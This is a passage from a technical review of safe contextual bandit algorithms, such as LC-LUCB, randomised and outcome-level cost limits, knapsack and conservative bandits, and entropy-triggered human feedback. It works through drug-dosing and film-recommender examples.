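where $\theta$ and $\mu$ are unknown weights. A person sets a ceiling $\tau$, and the agent must keep the expected cost $\mu^\top x_t$ at or below it in every round.

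The agent has to obey this limit from the first round, when it knows almost nothing about $\mu$. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore assume the agent has one safe action, with a known reward $r_0$ and a known cost $c_0$ below the ceiling. In a clinic, the safe action could be the treatment doctors already use. The safety gap is the difference $\tau-c_0$.

### Mixing a safe action with an uncertain one

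The LC-LUCB algorithm is pessimistic about costs and optimistic about rewards. It adds an uncertainty margin to each action's estimated cost and removes every action whose total exceeds the ceiling. It then adds a larger margin to the estimated reward of each remaining action and picks the action with the highest total.

A new drug at full dose would usually fail the cost test at first. But the agent may be able to combine it with the safe treatment. If the new drug's pessimistic cost is $\tilde c$, the largest share of it that the agent can use is

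$$\gamma=\frac{\tau-c_0}{\tilde c-c_0}.$$

Suppose the standard drug has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1, and the ceiling is 0.3. The agent estimates that the new drug has a reward of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25, each with an uncertainty of 0.25. The new drug's pessimistic cost is 0.50, so its largest safe share is $0.2/0.4$, or half a dose of each drug.

The agent then compares this mixture with the standard drug alone. The algorithm multiplies the uncertainty about reward by $1+2(1-r_0)/(\tau-c_0)$, which is 6 here, so the new drug's optimistic reward is $0.6+6\times0.25=2.1$. If we treat the standard drug's reward as certain, the mixture scores $0.5\times2.1+0.5\times0.5=1.3$ and the standard drug alone scores 0.5, so the agent picks the mixture. If the new drug's true cost is 0.26, the mixture's expected cost is 0.18, well below the ceiling. The new drug's share of the mixture rises as the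 agent learns more.

| Estimated cost of the new drug | Uncertainty | Pessimistic cost | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 77% |
| 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 100% |

The large multiplier on reward compensates for the caution about cost. The agent may have removed the best permitted action, and without a strong reason to try mixtures, it might stay with the standard drug and never find out.

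A small safety gap makes learning much slower. If the standard drug's cost were 0.28, the agent could start with only a 9% share of the new drug. The measured cost would contain 9% of the new drug's effect but the usual amount of noise, so the agent would need about 120 such patients to learn as much as it would from one patient on a full dose.

### What the agent can guarantee

With probability at least $1-\delta$, LC-LUCB keeps the expected cost below the ceiling in every one of the $T$ rounds. With the same probability, its regret is at most of the order of

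$$\Bigl(1+\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\Bigr)d\sqrt T,$$

ignoring logarithms, where $d$ is the number of features. The comparison is with the best action that respects the ceiling. The factor in brackets is 3.5 in the example and 26 if the standard drug's cost is 0.28.

Pacchiano and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the larger of two quantities, one proportional to $d\sqrt T$ and the other to $(1-r_0)/(\tau-c_0)^2$. Reducing the gap $\tau-c_0$ from 0.2 to 0.02 makes the second quantity 100 times as large. They leave open whether the bound with the squared gap is the best possible.

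These guarantees are much stronger than the film recommender's, but they depend on the linear model. For example, if two drugs interact so that half a dose of each causes more side effects than either drug alone, the calculated safe share would be wrong.

The experiments are small simulations. In one, with ten features and ceilings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, LC-LUCB had lower regret than Safe-LTS, an earlier method based on Thompson sampling, and stayed within the ceiling. It also did better on randomly generated problems with five and ten features. The safe action in these tests had no cost and no reward. The cost of a clinic's usual treatment would probably be closer to the ceiling, where the theory predicts the most difficulty.

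### Tossing a coin between separate actions

Some actions, such as showing a film, cannot be scaled down the way a drug dose can. When the arms are separate, playing the safe one reveals nothing about the others, so the agent cannot explore without risking a violation, as Pacchiano and colleagues point out. They therefore also consider a weaker limit, which applies to the expected cost of a randomised decision. Under this limit, the agent can choose the new action with probability $\gamma$ and the safe one otherwise. This also avoids the problem of drug interactions, because each patient receives only one drug.

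*Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, 2026) extends this approach to costs that are not linear. The agent keeps every cost function that fits the data well enough and randomises over actions only in ways that are safe under all of these functions. With high probability it stays within the cost limit in every round and every context, and under the paper's assumptions its regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. Part of the regret bound is again divided by the safety gap. Such a method could in principle represent a rule that depends on two features together, which a weighted sum could not do in the Warfarin test.

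When the agent randomises, however, the limit applies to the average risk across its possible actions, so a single action can exceed it. If a new drug causes an adverse event in 50% of patients and the standard one in 10%, a limit of 30% lets the agent give each drug to a random half of the patients. Every patient has a 30% risk before the drug is chosen, but those who receive the new drug have a 50% risk afterwards.

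A limit of this kind is a poor way to express a ban. Suppose the violent thriller has a cost of 1, the comedy 0, and the limit is 0.05. The child would rate the thriller 0.9 and the comedy 0.6, so the best policy under the limit shows the thriller on 5% of evenings, and an agent that learns perfectly will keep doing so. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020), an earlier paper on the same approach, proves that with $m$ limits there is always a best policy that uses at most $m+1$ arms. With one limit, that policy may mix one permitted film with one forbidden film.

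Lowering the ceiling to zero would rule out the thriller, but it would also leave no safety gap. The agent could no longer try any film that might be forbidden, and the regret bound would become infinite.

### Average, expected and realised costs

Limits on cost can apply to the average over a whole run, to the expected cost in each round, or to the outcome that actually occurs. The table compares three treatment plans under a ceiling of 0.3.

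| Plan | Average over the run | Expected cost in each round | Every outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost alternates between 0.1 and 0.5 | Within limit | Broken in half the rounds | Broken |
| Expected cost is always 0.25, but outcomes range from 0 to 1 | Within limit | Within limit | Sometimes broken |
| No outcome ever exceeds 0.3 | Within limit | Within limit | Within limit |

A limit on average cost lets low costs in some rounds offset high costs in others, and can let a benefit to one group offset harm to another. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints* describes a video platform that wants higher quality without more failed uploads. A limit on total reliability could leave low-quality videos unaffected while high-quality uploads failed more often. In a simulation in that paper, an agent with a cumulative limit broke the limit for individual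 decisions more than 40% of the time at the looser settings. A version that enforced the limit on each decision never broke it, but hardly departed from the existing policy.

Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, count only the rounds in which the expected cost exceeds the budget. Many earlier methods subtract a weighted cost from the reward and adjust the weight according to past violations. The weight usually starts at zero, so the agent first exceeds the budget and later becomes too cautious. In each round, Pandit and colleagues' method instead calculates the smallest weight that brings the currently estimated cost within the budget, up to a fixed maximum.

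The method was tested on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent picks one of six controllers for a drone, which may overshoot its target height by at most 1.75 cm on average. In the other, it picks one of eight daily heating and cooling schedules for a building, with a limit on discomfort. The method's total violations were six to nine times lower than those of two earlier methods. Its regret on the drone task was also lower, at 57 compared with 88 and 94. The earlier methods took about 10,000 flights to settle, and more than half of their violations occurred in that time. The new method settled within 1,000 flights.

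This method can exceed its budget, and the total excess cost can grow roughly in proportion to $\sqrt T$, so only the average excess per round shrinks towards zero. In the tests, the budget also applied to the average over all starting conditions, so the agent could exceed it for a heavily loaded drone and compensate with a lightly loaded one. A second version enforces the budget in every context, but requires a policy that is safe in all of them, such as a cautious fallback controller.

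### Limits on what actually happens

A patient who suffers a dangerous reaction gets no protection from a low expected cost. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, therefore limit the probability that the measured cost exceeds the ceiling:

$$P(C_t\le\tau)\ge1-\delta.$$

They study actions such as doses, where a higher dose makes the outcome less predictable as well as raising its expected cost. If $g$ is the strength of the dose, between 0 and 1, $m$ the expected cost at full strength and $\kappa$ the size of the noise, then the dose is safe when

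$$g\Bigl(m+\kappa\sqrt{2\ln\tfrac1\delta}\Bigr)\le\tau .$$

Suppose $m$ is 0.2, $\kappa$ is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.3. A limit on expected cost permits the full dose, but if the noise is normally distributed, about 16% of patients will exceed the ceiling at that dose. With $\delta=0.01$, the formula limits the strength to 0.60, and about 0.1% of patients will exceed the ceiling. This is below the permitted 1% because the formula also has to hold for other noise distributions.

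The agent doesn't know $m$, so it uses a pessimistic estimate. It also doesn't need to know a safe treatment in advance, because a dose of zero has no cost in this model. That assumption is more reasonable when the cost comes from a drug's side effects than when a patient will die without treatment.

In simulations with 10,000 rounds, the agent exceeded the ceiling in 0.02% of rounds, while an agent that limited only the expected cost did so in 13% to 24%, depending on the ceiling. Dragazis and Pacchiano acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair, since the second agent wasn't designed to limit individual outcomes. They also tested their method on NASA's records of battery use, treating current as the dose and temperature as the cost, but report only regret for that test.

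The regret bound is of order $d\sqrt T$ and doesn't depend on $\delta$. Regret doesn't include the 40% of the drug's benefit that the agent gives up for safety in the example, because the benchmark policy has to obey the same limit.

### Budgets and reward floors

*Thompson Sampling for Constrained Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) gives algorithms for two other, older kinds of constrained bandit, both of which limit only running totals.

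In bandits with knapsacks, each action uses a limited resource, such as an advertiser's money, and total use may not exceed a budget $B$. The agent randomly samples estimates of each action's reward and resource use, subtracts a penalty for the resource use from the reward, and chooses the action with the highest result. The penalty rises when the agent uses more than $B/T$ of the resource per round. This resembles the film recommender's weighted sum, except that the weight changes automatically. The agent stops once it has used up the budget.

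Conservative bandits have a floor on reward instead. A company may allow an agent to experiment as long as it never falls too far behind the company's existing policy. If $a_i$ is the agent's action in round $i$ and $b_i$ is the one the existing policy would take, the total expected reward must satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i(a_i)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i(b_i)\qquad\text{for every }t.$$

Before each new choice, Deb and colleagues' agent checks whether it could still meet the floor if its estimates were too high. If not, it takes the action the existing policy would take, which builds up a reserve for later experiments. With high probability, the agent never falls below the floor, and the number of rounds in which it uses the existing policy grows only with the square of the logarithm of $T$.

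Neither kind of limit can express a ban on particular actions. With a budget of ten violent films a year, the recommender would probably show all ten, because the child rates them highly. With a budget of zero, the algorithm would stop after its first round, whatever film it had shown. The regret bound would also be meaningless, because it contains the best possible total reward divided by $B$, which would be zero.

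A reward floor would even make the thriller more attractive. Suppose the existing policy always offers the comedy, which has a reward of 0.6, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The agent needs a reward of 0.54 per evening, so each showing of the thriller, with a reward of 0.9, adds 0.36 to its reserve. The floor protects the company from low ratings, so it does not address the parent's worry about a highly rated film.

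### Breaches that leave no measurement

All these methods assume that a cost appears soon after the action that caused it and that errors in measuring it average out to zero. Side effects and temperatures can roughly meet these assumptions, but many breaches of law or ethics do not. A doctor who treats a patient without consent may cause no side effects, so the measured cost would be zero. A single refused loan looks the same whether or not the lender discriminated, and discrimination may only become visible across thousands of applicants. Leaked personal data may cause harm years later, when nobody can trace the harm to one decision.

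An agent that counts complaints instead of breaches will miss some breaches, because only some of the people affected complain. If one in ten people treated unlawfully complains, an agent that keeps complaints below 5% of decisions could treat nearly half of all people unlawfully. More data would not correct this. It would only make the agent more certain of the complaint rate, and the agent's guarantee would still apply to complaints rather than breaches.

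An organisation can create the missing signal by having inspectors check a random sample of decisions. If they check one in 20, the agent needs about 20 times as many decisions to learn the same amount, and it has to rely on the safe action for longer.

### Asking only when the agent is uncertain

A person can also answer questions while the agent is in use. Seraj, Meng and Sylvain (2025), in *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback*, reduce the number of questions by asking only when the agent's policy is uncertain. They measure this by the entropy

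$$H=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ln\pi(a\mid s),$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in context $s$. The entropy is zero if the agent is sure to pick one action, and highest if it considers all of them equally likely. When it exceeds a threshold, an expert either recommends actions, one of which the agent takes, or imposes a penalty if the agent's own choice is not among those the expert would recommend.

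The experiments used three public labelling datasets as bandit problems, in which the agent earns 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. Simulated experts were right with a set probability. Agents that could ask these experts for feedback had lower regret than two comparison methods, while asking in fewer than 30% of training steps. The comparison favours the new method because its reported results are for the best threshold and the best level of expert accuracy.

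Better experts did not always help. The table shows the regret of one learning algorithm, PPO, on the Delicious dataset.

| Feedback | Expert right 20% of the time | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended actions | 111 | 134 | 175 | 137 |
| Penalties | 101 | 119 | 127 | 140 |

Seraj and colleagues suggest that an accurate expert makes the agent explore too little, while a poor one makes it try more actions. But their regret bound falls as experts become more accurate, so it doesn't predict this result. With a different algorithm, bootstrapped Thompson sampling, and a different dataset, regret was about 197 at every level of expert accuracy.

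The feedback in this study is about which action earns a reward, and the same trigger would work badly for deciding when to ask about permission. An agent that has learned how much the child likes the thriller may choose it with a probability of 98%. The entropy is then only 0.10, so the agent is unlikely to ask whether the parent allows it. If the agent were equally likely to choose either of two comedies, the entropy would be 0.69 and it would ask, even though the parent allows both.

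It would be better for the agent to ask when it is uncertain about the rule itself. The film recommender already has a best guess and a standard deviation for each film's permission, so it could ask whenever the guess lies within two standard deviations of 0.5. In the earlier example with $v=0.3$, it would stop asking about the thriller after one refusal and about the comedy after four approvals, so the parent would answer five questions instead of 18. The agent would also ask again on an unfamiliar kind of evening, provided its context included the features that made the evening different.
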